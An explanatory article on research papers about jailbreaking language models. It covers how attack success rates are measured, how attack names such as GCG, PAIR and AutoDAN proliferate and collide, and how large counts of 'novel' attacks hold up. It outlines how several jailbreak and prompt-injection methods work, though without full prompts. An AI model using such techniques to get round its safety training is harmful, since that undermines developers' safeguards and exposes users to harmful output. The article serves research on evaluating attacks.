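# Names, acronyms and claims to be first in papers on jailbreaking language models

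## What does a jailbreak paper claim, and what would make it new?

A jailbreak attack is a way of getting a safety-trained language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to get around the manufacturer's software restrictions. Since 2023 researchers have published hundreds of papers on such attacks. Many of these papers name a method, explain what is new about it, and include a table in which it beats earlier methods. Judging how much any one paper adds requires some background on how models learn to refuse, how researchers count a success, and how a paper gets from a public website into a conference and then into other papers' reference lists.

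### Refusal, and the attacks of 2023

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Developers then train it further to decline certain requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of doing this: supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model example answers to imitate; a variation in which the examples include reasoning that justifies the safety decision; and preference optimization, which pushes the model toward the better of two answers. No method met all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct.

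Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either comply with a request or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call this brittle in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, because the decision depends so much on wording. OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally phrased technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused the same question when the phrasing hinted at bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, while a partial, harmless answer can still get a good deal. A model trained this way may neither refuse nor provide anything harmful, and a test that only looks for refusals will wrongly count that response as a successful jailbreak.

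Users found jailbreaks before academics did. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people traded jailbreak prompts on social media and collected them on a website. In spring 2023, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took 78 prompts from that website, sorted them into ten patterns, and found that 97% used some form of pretending. In July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an explanation of why such prompts work. The same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that became the usual baseline for later work.

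### What an attack success rate counts

Jailbreak papers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the procedure formally. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey, common in security research, that organizes existing work instead of adding a new method.) The attacker transforms a harmful request P, the model answers the transformed request with a response R, and the attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge is given the original request because the transformed one may look nothing like it.

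This leaves open who judges, and the choice of judge can outweigh the differences between attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open models with the same fifty requests. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that no refusal phrase appeared, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The change of judge moved translation from first place among the eight to last. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed just translated the request back into English.

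An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a 2023 paper that reported 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. The 2023 paper generated 392 responses per request for its own method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response per request for GCG. The 58-point gap is therefore hard to read as a difference between the two attacks.

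Published success rates look mostly reproducible under their original settings, but comparing rates from different papers can mislead. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild thirty published attacks from the papers and run each under its original settings. The rebuilt attacks scored within 0.26 percentage points of the published rates on average, though individual attacks typically landed 5.7 points above or below. The average makes the match look slightly better than it was, because the system gave an attack an extra round of repair only when it fell well short of the published score, not when it overshot.

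### The parts of a paper, and its route to publication

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known example that contains all the usual parts. It gives its attack a coined name, PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It claims, with the customary qualifier "to the best of our knowledge", that PAIR is the first automated jailbreak shown to work on Google's Gemini-Pro. It sorts related work into groups and notes what each group lacks. The related-work section of *MasterKey* (2023) is blunter, stating that unlike previous studies, "our research delves deeper". The PAIR paper also has a table comparing its results with baselines, which are earlier methods. Against the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and needed about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% and needed about 256,000.

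Authors typically post jailbreak papers publicly as preprints, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. When they submit a paper to a conference, reviewers score it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks reviewers whether a submission offers new insights or deepens understanding, and whether it makes clear how it differs from previous contributions. ICLR, another machine learning conference, asks whether the work is "well-placed in the literature" and adds new knowledge, and tells reviewers that this does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results. Neither conference's questions call for a catchy name or a record score. Conferences also excuse authors for not comparing their work with concurrent work, meaning work published so close in time that they could not reasonably have taken it into account.

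Researchers often use and cite a jailbreak paper before it is formally published. Chao and colleagues posted PAIR in October 2023, and other researchers were using it as a baseline by May 2024, but the conference version did not come out until 2025. Preprints can also change after they are posted. The claim about Gemini-Pro cannot have been in the October 2023 version, because Google did not announce that model until December. It appears in a revision dated July 2024. The date of a preprint is therefore a poor guide to the date of any particular claim in it, which makes it harder to work out who was first.

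### Five things that can be new

In a blog post for ICLR, whose title already urges researchers to stop, Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, asks them to decide whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better attack on an existing one. That is the right distinction, but two boxes are too few for a literature of this size. A finer scale, running from most to least informative, has five steps:

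1. A weakness nobody had described.
2. A new attack family, where a family is a group of attacks that rely on the same weakness in the model.
3. A new way of searching for prompts.
4. A new target model or language.
5. A higher score.

The steps are ordered by what a defender learns from each. Steps 3 to 5 all produce variants, which change the wording, target or search procedure of an earlier attack but exploit the same weakness. Fixing that weakness should stop them all, at least in principle.

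*Jailbroken* belongs at the top because it offered a new explanation of why jailbreaks, which were already well known, worked. Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Under competing objectives, the pressure to be helpful and follow instructions works against the pressure to be safe. Under mismatched generalization, the model has abilities in areas that its much narrower safety training never covered. The explanation also helped predict which attacks would work, since those the researchers built from the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two ideas.

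GCG is the standard example of a new family, though a slightly awkward one. Researchers had known for a decade that small, calculated changes to an input can fool an image classifier. Chat models had resisted automated attacks of that kind, and some earlier papers reported failing to build reliable ones. Zou and colleagues announced "a new class of adversarial attacks", but conceded in the same passage that its elements had existed "in very similar forms". They say it differs from its closest ancestor, a 2020 method called AutoPrompt, in one seemingly minor respect. GCG could therefore be placed at step 3. The case for step 2 is that defenders had a new threat to plan for, because prompts found automatically on small open models also worked on commercial ones, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

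PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise jailbreak prompts. The automated search is new, but the prompts it produces are readable persuasion of a kind that people were already writing by hand. The paper shows that exploiting a known weakness takes little effort, which matters in practice, but it reveals little about the weakness itself.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) applies a known weakness to new languages. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 79% when an attacker could pick the best result from four languages with little training data. Zulu, the most effective of the four, reached 53% on its own. Wei and colleagues had already listed translation as an instance of mismatched generalization, and Yong and colleagues classify their result the same way. They also mention concurrent work with similar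 findings. This is a good example of how to present a step-4 result. The scale measures novelty rather than importance, and this result is important because, by their count, around 1.2 billion people speak such languages.

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an example of a paper whose claim is a higher score. Its method, I-GCG, refines GCG and reaches a success rate of "nearly 100%" on four models, ahead of seven baselines. The refinements also alter the search, so a generous reader might place the paper a step higher, but its title and the method's name both make clear that it improves on earlier work. It is unclear how much the extra points mean, because GCG's own score on versions of Vicuna varies widely between papers. Zou and colleagues reported 99 successes out of 100, Chao and colleagues got 56%, and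 Nguyen, Menon and colleagues got between 34% and 90% depending on the judge. The model versions, requests and search settings also differed. A gain of a few points is small compared with that variation. Rando observes that researchers testing robustness still use the original GCG rather than its marginally better successors.

### How presentation can inflate novelty

There are three ways a paper can seem to belong higher on this scale than it does, even if all its numbers are correct.

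One idea can circulate under many names. DAN, a prompt that spread on social media, and DeepInception, a published method, both depend on drawing the model into a fiction, but their names don't show this. Fang and colleagues observe that authors often present jailbreaks as lightweight variants of a prompt or program, so many names could refer to similar attacks, though the number of distinct attacks is a separate question. People need a name to cite a method or install its code, and a name like I-GCG also shows that the method derives from GCG. But a name that hides a variant's origin is misleading, because a reader who meets five unfamiliar acronyms will tend to assume they are five ideas.

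A claim to be first can ignore earlier work or define its terms so that the earlier work doesn't count. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no taxonomy of jailbreak methods existed, then described building one, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They disclosed the source, so nobody was misled, but their claim holds only if the guide's list does not count as a taxonomy. "First automated jailbreak shown to work on Gemini-Pro" is narrow enough to be quite possibly true, but that narrowness also makes it a step-4 claim, despite the word "first".

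Finally, a comparison can omit the closest rival. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG and a collection of handwritten prompts. They discussed earlier tools for automating readable prompts, arguably PAIR's nearest relatives, but left them out of the baselines because those tools needed manual effort or retraining. The table therefore does not show how much PAIR improved on them. A comparison can also omit the plain request, sent repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model fifty times with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the judges were not identical and many of the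 requests were too mild to deserve refusal. Anyone who reports a best-of-many score for a new attack should show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

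## How do jailbreak papers name their attacks?

Most jailbreak papers name their attack, and many of the names describe the technique. ArtPrompt uses ASCII art, CodeAttack uses code completion, and QROA stands for "Query-Response Optimization Attack". Other names add to the name of an existing attack, as AttnGCG, AmpleGCG and I-GCG do with GCG.

Researchers also borrow names from the users who found the first jailbreaks. Several automated attacks, starting with AutoDAN, are named after DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that spread on social media. Other names contain all or part of the word "jailbreak", such as AutoJailbreak, EnJa (for Ensemble Jailbreak), RLbreaker and SequentialBreak.

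Some names come from fiction, myth and psychology. DeepInception is subtitled "Hypnotize Large Language Model to Be Jailbreaker". Agent Smith, an attack that spreads among AI agents, shares its name with the self-copying villain of the *Matrix* films. Cognitive Overload and SoP both take their names from psychology. SoP's subtitle refers to social facilitation, the effect of other people's presence on how well someone performs.

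Jailbreak papers usually put the attack's name at the front of the title, followed by a colon and a description. This format was still in use in July 2026, when *RoguePrompt: Dual-Layer Encoding for Self-Reconstruction to Circumvent LLM Moderation* appeared.

### A count from one list

Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs* (2024) is a copy of a public GitHub reading list as it stood on December 4, 2024. It lists 79 papers under black-box attacks, which only require sending prompts and reading the answers, and 30 under white-box attacks, which require access to the model's internals. The table below covers these 109 titles.

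A title counts as opening with a coined name if the text before the first colon is an acronym, an invented word or a borrowed proper name for the paper's own method, tool or model. The wider count also includes ordinary phrases used as names, such as Tree of Attacks and Cognitive Overload. Neither count includes phrases that are only decoration, such as "A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing". The year comes from the paper's arXiv number, because the list's dates are often much later. GPTFUZZER, for example, is listed under June 2024 but has an arXiv number from September 2023. Six papers link to other sites, so their years come from the list.

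| Year | Titles | Open with a coined name | Wider count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 8 (30%) |
| 2024 | 81 | 29 (36%) | 37 (46%) |
| All | 109 | 35 (32%) | 45 (41%) |

The share is higher in 2024 than in 2023, but with only 27 titles for 2023, the difference could easily be chance. Sorting the phrases also takes some judgment, which is why the table has two columns. The list is not a neutral sample either, because its maintainer set out to collect "state-of-the-art, novel, exciting jailbreak methods", and the same GitHub account hosts the code for FlipAttack, one of the named attacks.

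Short names are more common than titles alone suggest. For another 37 papers, the list adds a short name in brackets, and only two of their titles open with that name. GCG and PAIR, for example, do not appear in the titles of the papers that introduced them. Altogether 72 of the 109 papers, about two-thirds, have a short name. Some of these names are not very informative. The list gives *Open Sesame!* the name GA, the standard abbreviation for genetic algorithm, which is the method it uses. It gives the name DAN to a study of jailbreak prompts that ordinary users wrote.

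### Acronyms across machine learning

The habit of using acronyms did not start with jailbreak papers. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) measured acronyms in the titles and abstracts of three collections: 24.5 million papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research (1990 to 2025), about 2.8 million from arXiv (1991 to 2025), and 24,772 from NeurIPS (1987 to 2024). They treated arXiv papers in eleven subject categories as machine learning and the other arXiv papers as a control group.

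Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. In arXiv machine learning titles they rose from 1.60 in 2007 to 4.64 in 2025, or about one acronym for every two ten-word titles, while the rate in other arXiv titles stayed between roughly 2.1 and 2.8. But NeurIPS titles did not have a higher rate than PubMed titles until 2024, and PubMed abstracts still contain about one and a half times as many acronyms as NeurIPS abstracts.

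The bigger difference is that machine learning papers reuse acronyms less. Many acronyms in medical abstracts are shared vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and diseases, while most in machine learning belong to one paper or a handful. Of the 12,206 different acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts, 89% appear fewer than ten times, as do 88% of those in arXiv machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan compare this with a baseline of 79% for science as a whole, from a 2020 study. Part of that ten-point gap may come from size, because an acronym has far fewer chances to recur in 25,000 papers than in millions. The control group is a closer match for arXiv machine learning, and its figure is about 83%, which narrows the gap to five points.

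Rangarajan and Krishnan's definition of an acronym misses many jailbreak names. They count a word if it has at least two capital letters and at least as many capitals as lowercase letters and digits combined. GCG and AutoDAN qualify, but DeepInception, FlipAttack, CodeChameleon and at least eleven more of the 35 coined names in the table do not. "LLM" always qualifies, so in RoguePrompt's title the rule counts "LLM" and misses the name. A rising rate therefore mixes new names with standard terms. The study's eleven subject categories also leave out cryptography and security, where arXiv files some jailbreak papers, including *MasterKey*, so those papers end up in the control group. The study is good evidence that acronyms are becoming more common in machine learning titles, and jailbreak papers look like part of that trend, but Rangarajan and Krishnan did not measure them separately.

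Rangarajan and Krishnan also found that NeurIPS abstracts have become harder to read. Their average score on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher means easier, fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Scores on the other standard readability formulas they applied also worsened. Sensational language, such as words that stress novelty or importance, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. But when they asked six language models to rate the same abstracts, the ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then improved. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the models respond to the surface polish of AI-assisted writing. The formulas may also miss something about how clear a technical abstract is, since they mostly measure sentence and word length and count unfamiliar words.

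Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of each year's NeurIPS papers had slightly more readable abstracts than the least-cited tenth. The most-cited abstracts scored 20.8 on Flesch Reading Ease and the least-cited 18.7, and 12 of the 15 measures showed a difference in the same direction. Both scores indicate very difficult text. The comparison did not cover acronyms, so it does not show whether a coined name helps or hurts a paper's citations.

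They want NeurIPS to limit each abstract to two new acronyms, not counting terms on an approved list. An acronym that names a specific system would need one line explaining what the system does. They answer the objection that acronyms save experts time by arguing that only reused acronyms do. Nobody has yet tested whether the rules would work. Of these rules, the one-line explanation would help jailbreak papers most, since a reader could see from the abstract what kind of attack the name refers to.

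### Names that collide and names that change

In October 2023, two groups each posted a paper about an attack called AutoDAN. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) explained the name as "Automatically generating DAN-series-like jailbreak prompts". Their attack starts with prompts written by people and improves them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the best candidates. Zhu and colleagues (2023) expanded the name as "Automatically Do-Anything-Now". Their attack writes a prompt from scratch using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the model's output.

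Both groups wanted readable prompts, because a simple filter can catch the gibberish that GCG produces, but their methods have little in common. Zhu and colleagues cited the other paper in an appendix as concurrent work but did not mention that its attack had the same name. As a result, one passage compares "AutoDAN" with a group of attacks that includes the other AutoDAN.

Two attacks share the name AutoDAN, which can cause confusion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that genetic-algorithm attacks, such as the AutoDAN of Liu, Xu and colleagues, often succeed on Llama 2 while keeping their prompts readable, which their own AutoDAN struggles to do. Someone who sees a success rate for "AutoDAN" on Llama 2 therefore has to check the citation to know which attack was tested. The reading list has both papers in its white-box section under the same short name. Neither group gave up the name. Liu,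 Xu and colleagues published their paper at ICLR in 2024 under its original title. Zhu and colleagues presented theirs at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop with the subtitle "Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models", and later changed it to "Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models", which makes the two papers easier to tell apart.

More papers have since used the name. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) sounds like a faster version of the first AutoDAN, but its authors call it "fundamentally different" and write that the two are similar only in producing prompts that preserve meaning. It replaces the genetic algorithm with several AI agents that look for new jailbreak strategies, and it needs neither handwritten prompts to start from nor access to the target model's internals. The code comes from a Wisconsin lab, and two of the first AutoDAN's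 four authors were at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, so the name may mark one group's line of work. But it gives the wrong idea of how the attacks are related. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) extends the name again, and its subtitle also refers to exploring strategies.

As with AutoDAN, two attacks from early 2024 share a name, except for the capitals. PANDORA divides work among several cooperating agents, and Pandora plants material in documents a chatbot looks up.

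One paper can also have several names, and *MasterKey* has had at least three titles. It appeared on arXiv on July 16, 2023, and was revised on October 25. Its arXiv title is now "MasterKey: Automated Jailbreak Across Multiple Large Language Model Chatbots", but the abstract still introduces the work with "we present Jailbreaker". arXiv's version history doesn't show earlier titles. The old title does appear in Promptfoo's *Automated LLM Jailbreak Framework* (2023), an entry in a security company's database of attacks, which has "Jailbreaker" in the paper's title and "MASTER KEY" in the description. The title almost certainly changed between July and October.

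By the 2024 NDSS security conference, *MasterKey* had a new subtitle, "Automated Jailbreaking of Large Language Model Chatbots". A press article by Banias (2024) also gives this title to the October 2023 revision, but the arXiv record has a different one. Perhaps the authors changed the title in the document but not in the record, or Banias used the conference title. Zhu and colleagues still cite the second title, while *RoguePrompt* cites the third. Someone who finds "Jailbreaker" in one place and "MasterKey" in another could reasonably think they are two attacks.

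Another paper got its name only when it was formally published. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), the comparison of 17 jailbreaks from which Chouldechova and colleagues took their 160 requests, appeared on arXiv in February 2024 and kept that title in a December revision. When Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published it at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2025, they renamed it *JailbreakRadar* and made the old title the subtitle.

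The abstract also changed, mostly becoming more modest. "The first large-scale measurement" became "a large-scale evaluation", and 17 "cutting-edge" methods became 17 "representative" ones. The paper gained a catchy name when it dropped a claim to be first, so the two habits do not always go together. This renaming is less confusing than MasterKey's because a search for the old title still finds the new one.

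### When a name helps and when it misleads

The reasons for naming attacks are mostly practical. "GCG" is much easier to write than *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and a results table has no room for the full title. Software and benchmarks need names too. A name can also be more precise than a citation when one paper contains several methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues, for example, compared a basic version of their attack, AutoDAN-GA, with the full version, AutoDAN-HGA. Many papers in the reading list have a short name that their titles do not open with, which suggests that people want names even when the title doesn't include one.

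A good name is distinctive enough to search for. QROA and DrAttack are easy to find, while PAIR, PAL and GUARD are harder because they are ordinary words. GUARD is especially awkward because it is a method for generating jailbreaks, while Llama Guard, WildGuard and several other systems with "Guard" in their names are defenses.

Most names are labels that imply nothing about novelty, whether they are arbitrary acronyms like PAL or plain descriptions like CodeAttack. Names like AttnGCG and I-GCG are better because they credit an earlier attack, GCG. It would be unfair to treat an acronym as a sign that a paper oversells its contribution.

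Misleading names give a false idea of how attacks are related. Two methods with the same name look like one method, and one paper with two names looks like two papers. A name can also hide an attack's origin or, like AutoDAN-Turbo, suggest a closer link to an earlier attack, in this case AutoDAN, than the paper describes. AutoDAN-Turbo's name makes the attack look less new than its authors believe it is, so misleading names do not always exaggerate novelty.

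Names from fiction and psychology are harder to judge. "Hypnotize" and "cognitive overload" may be useful analogies, and a researcher who thinks about human psychology may find an attack that others missed. But such names can suggest that researchers have found a new mechanism in the model when the attack uses a familiar weakness. DeepInception's name and subtitle suggest hypnosis and nested dreams, but the attack relies on fiction, as DAN does.

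## How many distinct attacks lie behind the names?

AutoDAN and MasterKey show that names can mislead readers. It is harder to tell how often this happens across the literature, because two problems make attacks difficult to count.

One attack can have many labels. Papers that cite GCG may use "GCG attack", "greedy coordinate gradient" or something vaguer. This makes papers about GCG harder to find, but the different labels aren't claims to a new attack. In other cases, several groups each present the same idea as a new method, under different names. Variant labels for one attack can simply be merged, but finding repeated ideas requires comparing how the attacks work.

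Any count of attacks also depends on the unit. The test suite in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses three. A primitive is a single technique, a composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with every detail fixed. Ten primitives can form 45 pairs, and if each primitive has three possible settings, those pairs produce 405 variants. A paper could name any one of these variants and truthfully claim to be the first to publish it.

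### A count across 932 papers

The largest count comes from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They started with 932 arXiv papers, dated 2023 to April 2026, from Promptfoo's database of attacks. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every specific, named attack in each paper, with a description, whether the paper introduced the attack, and the original source if it did not. They told the model to skip defenses, metrics, umbrella terms and attacks that tamper with a model's training. It found 6,366 qualifying mentions of attacks in 863 papers and none in the other 69.

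The researchers then merged mentions that referred to the same attack. They standardized the spelling and built more than 50 clusters of aliases by hand, with rules to keep specific attacks such as GCG separate from general terms such as "gradient-based". This left 2,521 groups, 60% fewer than the number of mentions.

Finally, they sorted the groups into a hierarchy whose lowest level has 507 types of attack. Gemini made 95% of these assignments from the attacks' descriptions, and the rest came from simple name matching. The researchers added 106 of the types as placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentions, so the other 401 contain groups. They found a type for 2,360 of the groups and dropped the other 161 after reviewing them.

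That is almost six groups per occupied type, the closest the study comes to counting ideas instead of names. But the types vary widely in size. Sixty hold ten or more different techniques each, and Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting the largest. The total also includes attacks that are not jailbreaks, such as those that steal private data or run up a service's computing costs.

### How reliable the count is

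To check the extraction, an expert read 13 of the papers. All 76 attacks that Gemini had listed were real, but it had missed nine others that the papers described in enough detail to count. All nine were lesser-known attacks, which is a problem for a study of novelty. The researchers argue that Gemini is less likely to miss a paper's own new attack, because the paper describes it at length.

The sorting into types is less certain. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 200 assignments correct, but when two experts independently checked 115 assignments, one accepted 92% and the other 72%, mainly because the stricter expert wanted a more specific type. The two experts chose the same type 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions as Gemini, assigned the same type as Gemini 63% of the time. Agreement was much better at the broadest level, where the two models matched on 94.5% of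 attacks. That level is the one that matters for the study's main purpose, finding out what kinds of attack the standard benchmarks leave untested, but the number of distinct attacks depends on the finest level, where agreement is weakest.

Promptfoo also does not publish its criteria for including papers in the source database. Iyer and colleagues compared their collection with the reference list of an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers that should have qualified. They point out that other papers in the collection describe the techniques from all 18 missing papers. This addresses the concern for identifying types of attack, but establishing who came first requires the original papers. The collection is also weighted toward recent work, with 305 papers from the first few months of 2026 and three from the first half of 2023.

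### What "novel" means in the figures

The study counts 628 jailbreaking attacks as novel out of 2,869 mentions, a novelty rate of 21.9%. But those mentions refer to only 1,350 groups, and 628 is 46.5% of that total. The table below shows both percentages for every category. Its second row covers methods for finding attack prompts, such as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. The study counts these methods separately from the kinds of prompt they produce.

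| Category | Groups | Mentions | Counted as novel | Share of groups | Share of mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | 1,350 | 2,869 | 628 | 46.5% | 21.9% |
| Methods for generating attacks | 492 | 2,465 | 270 | 54.9% | 11.0% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 267 | 472 | 148 | 55.4% | 31.4% |
| Service disruption | 103 | 134 | 46 | 44.7% | 34.3% |
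| Information disclosure | 84 | 101 | 40 | 47.6% | 39.6% |
| Interference with text generation | 62 | 82 | 34 | 54.8% | 41.5% |

The two shares differ because an attack is normally new in only one paper, while any number of later papers can mention it. GCG is the extreme case. One paper introduced it and 376 mention it, so it is 100% novel when counting groups but roughly 0.3% novel when counting mentions. A low novel share by mentions therefore shows that papers often discuss older attacks, not that few attacks are new.

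This changes the ranking of the categories. Iyer and colleagues infer from the 11.0% figure that research on generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement. When counted by groups, that category ranks second, with a share of 54.9%. Its share of mentions is low mostly because papers repeatedly mention a few famous methods, with about five mentions per group compared with two for jailbreaking. Service disruption, which they describe as expanding rapidly, has the lowest share by groups.

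The share of groups is the better figure for counting attacks, but it does not measure originality either. The instructions to Gemini, printed in the study's appendix, were to mark an attack as novel if the paper "explicitly proposes, introduces, or presents the attack as its own contribution". Gemini did not compare the attack with earlier ones, so the 628 are attacks that some paper claimed as its own.

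The remaining 722 groups are not copies either. Many are probably attacks that papers in the collection cite but whose original papers Promptfoo did not collect. Such an attack counts as not novel even if it was original, so a more complete database would raise the share. The share may also be slightly too high, because the novel attacks in the table add up to 1,166, while the text gives 1,133 groups with verified novel status. The difference of 33 equals the number of claims that the researchers corrected, so the table may show the figures from before the correction. Even if all 33 were jailbreaks, the share for jailbreaking would only fall to 44.1%.

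### Why so few false claims turned up

Iyer and colleagues searched for false claims of novelty by looking for cases in which several papers claimed the same attack, and for other claims that seemed suspicious. They reviewed all 76 cases by hand and corrected 33 claims. Of these, 15 were general category labels that Gemini had mistaken for new attacks, nine were duplicates from a single paper, and four involved different attacks sharing a name. Only five were rediscoveries, in which a paper presented a known attack as new without crediting the earlier work.

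The method could not have found many more than these five out of more than a thousand, so the low count doesn't show that false claims are rare. Two claims conflict only if both attacks are in the same group, and the researchers built the groups mainly from names. If someone had republished PAIR's idea under a new acronym, the two names would most likely have formed two groups, and the search would have missed the false claim to novelty.

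It also needs both papers to be in the collection, and it misses papers that claim credit for an attack invented by social media users, since those users never published a claim. The researchers acknowledge part of this and call 1,133 an upper bound. Their records of where each attack came from cannot fill the gap, because in a check of 100 of these attributions, 72 were right, 14 were wrong and 14 were too vague to judge. The wrong ones often credited the first academic paper to study an attack that users had already invented.

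The types with many groups are better evidence of repeated ideas. Papers presented 27 of the 67 groups in GCG's type as new. They did the same for 40 of the 57 groups that use PAIR's approach, iterative refinement by a language model, for 35 of the 56 that use reinforcement learning, and for 17 of the 25 in which a language model evolves a pool of prompts. Together, these four types contain 119 attacks that papers presented as new.

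On the five-step scale set out earlier, most of the 119 are probably, at best, new ways of searching for prompts, because they are grouped into types by how they search. Those of the same type need not be identical. The researchers suggest dividing the GCG type into four groups, according to which part of the search a method changes, but that would still leave an average of about seven supposedly new attacks in each group.

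### How the rate has changed

The study also tracks the novelty rate over time. The next table leaves out the first half of 2023, which has only three papers, and adds the average numbers of mentions and novel attacks per paper.

| Period | Papers with attacks | Novel share of mentions | Mentions per paper | Novel attacks per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 26.9% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
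| Early 2024 | 74 | 19.1% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 14.7% | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 16.8% | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 17.9% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 2026, to April 10 | 259 | 20.4% | 6.8 | 1.4 |

Iyer and colleagues write that the rate settled at about 18% and conclude that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy". The data support neither claim. The rate has risen in every period since late 2024. The 18% is a share of all mentions, including repeated mentions of old attacks, and "novel" describes only how a paper presented its attack.

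About half of the fall between late 2023 and late 2024 happened because papers mentioned more attacks, as one would expect in a growing literature. The rest came from a drop in the number of attacks that the average paper presented as its own, from 1.6 to 1.2, which has since partly reversed. The total number of such attacks rose about fivefold between late 2023 and early 2026, while the number of papers rose about sixfold, so researchers show little sign of running out of attacks to present as new. These figures don't measure whether those attacks contain new ideas.

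### The 29 labels for GCG

Iyer and colleagues found 29 different labels for GCG across 376 papers and 11 for AutoDAN across 259. They call this severe fragmentation that "inflates apparent novelty", and introduce the GCG example by saying that researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations.

The 29 labels do not show how many papers rebranded GCG, that is, presented it under a new name as their own invention. The labels come from papers that mention GCG, and one listed alias, "universal adversarial suffix", describes what GCG produces. A paper that uses this phrase and cites Zou and colleagues credits them, though carelessly. The labels do not inflate the study's own total either, because the merging step had already reduced them to one group. They would, however, mislead someone who counted or searched for attacks by name alone.

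The reverse problem, in which one name covers several things, may do more damage. The researchers credit AutoDAN to Liu, Xu and colleagues, but two attacks have that name, so some of the 259 papers may mean the other one. Even "GCG" does not always refer to the same procedure. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates for GCG on the same Llama 2 model and the same set of requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Chance probably explains part of the spread, since GCG's search is partly random, and differences in implementation also matter. The version in *Sockpuppetting* stops early when it no longer finds better candidates, which may have lowered its score.

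### Thirty attacks in one framework

Comparing how attacks work requires running them, or at least reading their code. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild thirty published attacks in a common framework called Jailbreak Foundry. They report that on average 82.5% of the code behind each attack is shared. Because of how this figure is calculated, it is not evidence that the attacks are mostly the same.

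Every attack in the framework uses a shared library of 2,014 lines, which formats prompts, sends requests to models, puts the responses into a standard form and keeps logs. If an attack needs m further lines of its own, its shared portion is 2,014 / (2,014 + m). DeepInception needs 101 lines, which gives 95%, and GTA needs 1,385, which gives 59%. The average over 26 attacks is 82.5%. (Four of the papers contributed two versions of one attack, which count once here.) The calculation doesn't compare attacks with one another, so two attacks with nothing else in common would still each get a high figure. A library twice as long would raise the average to about 90% without any change to the attacks.

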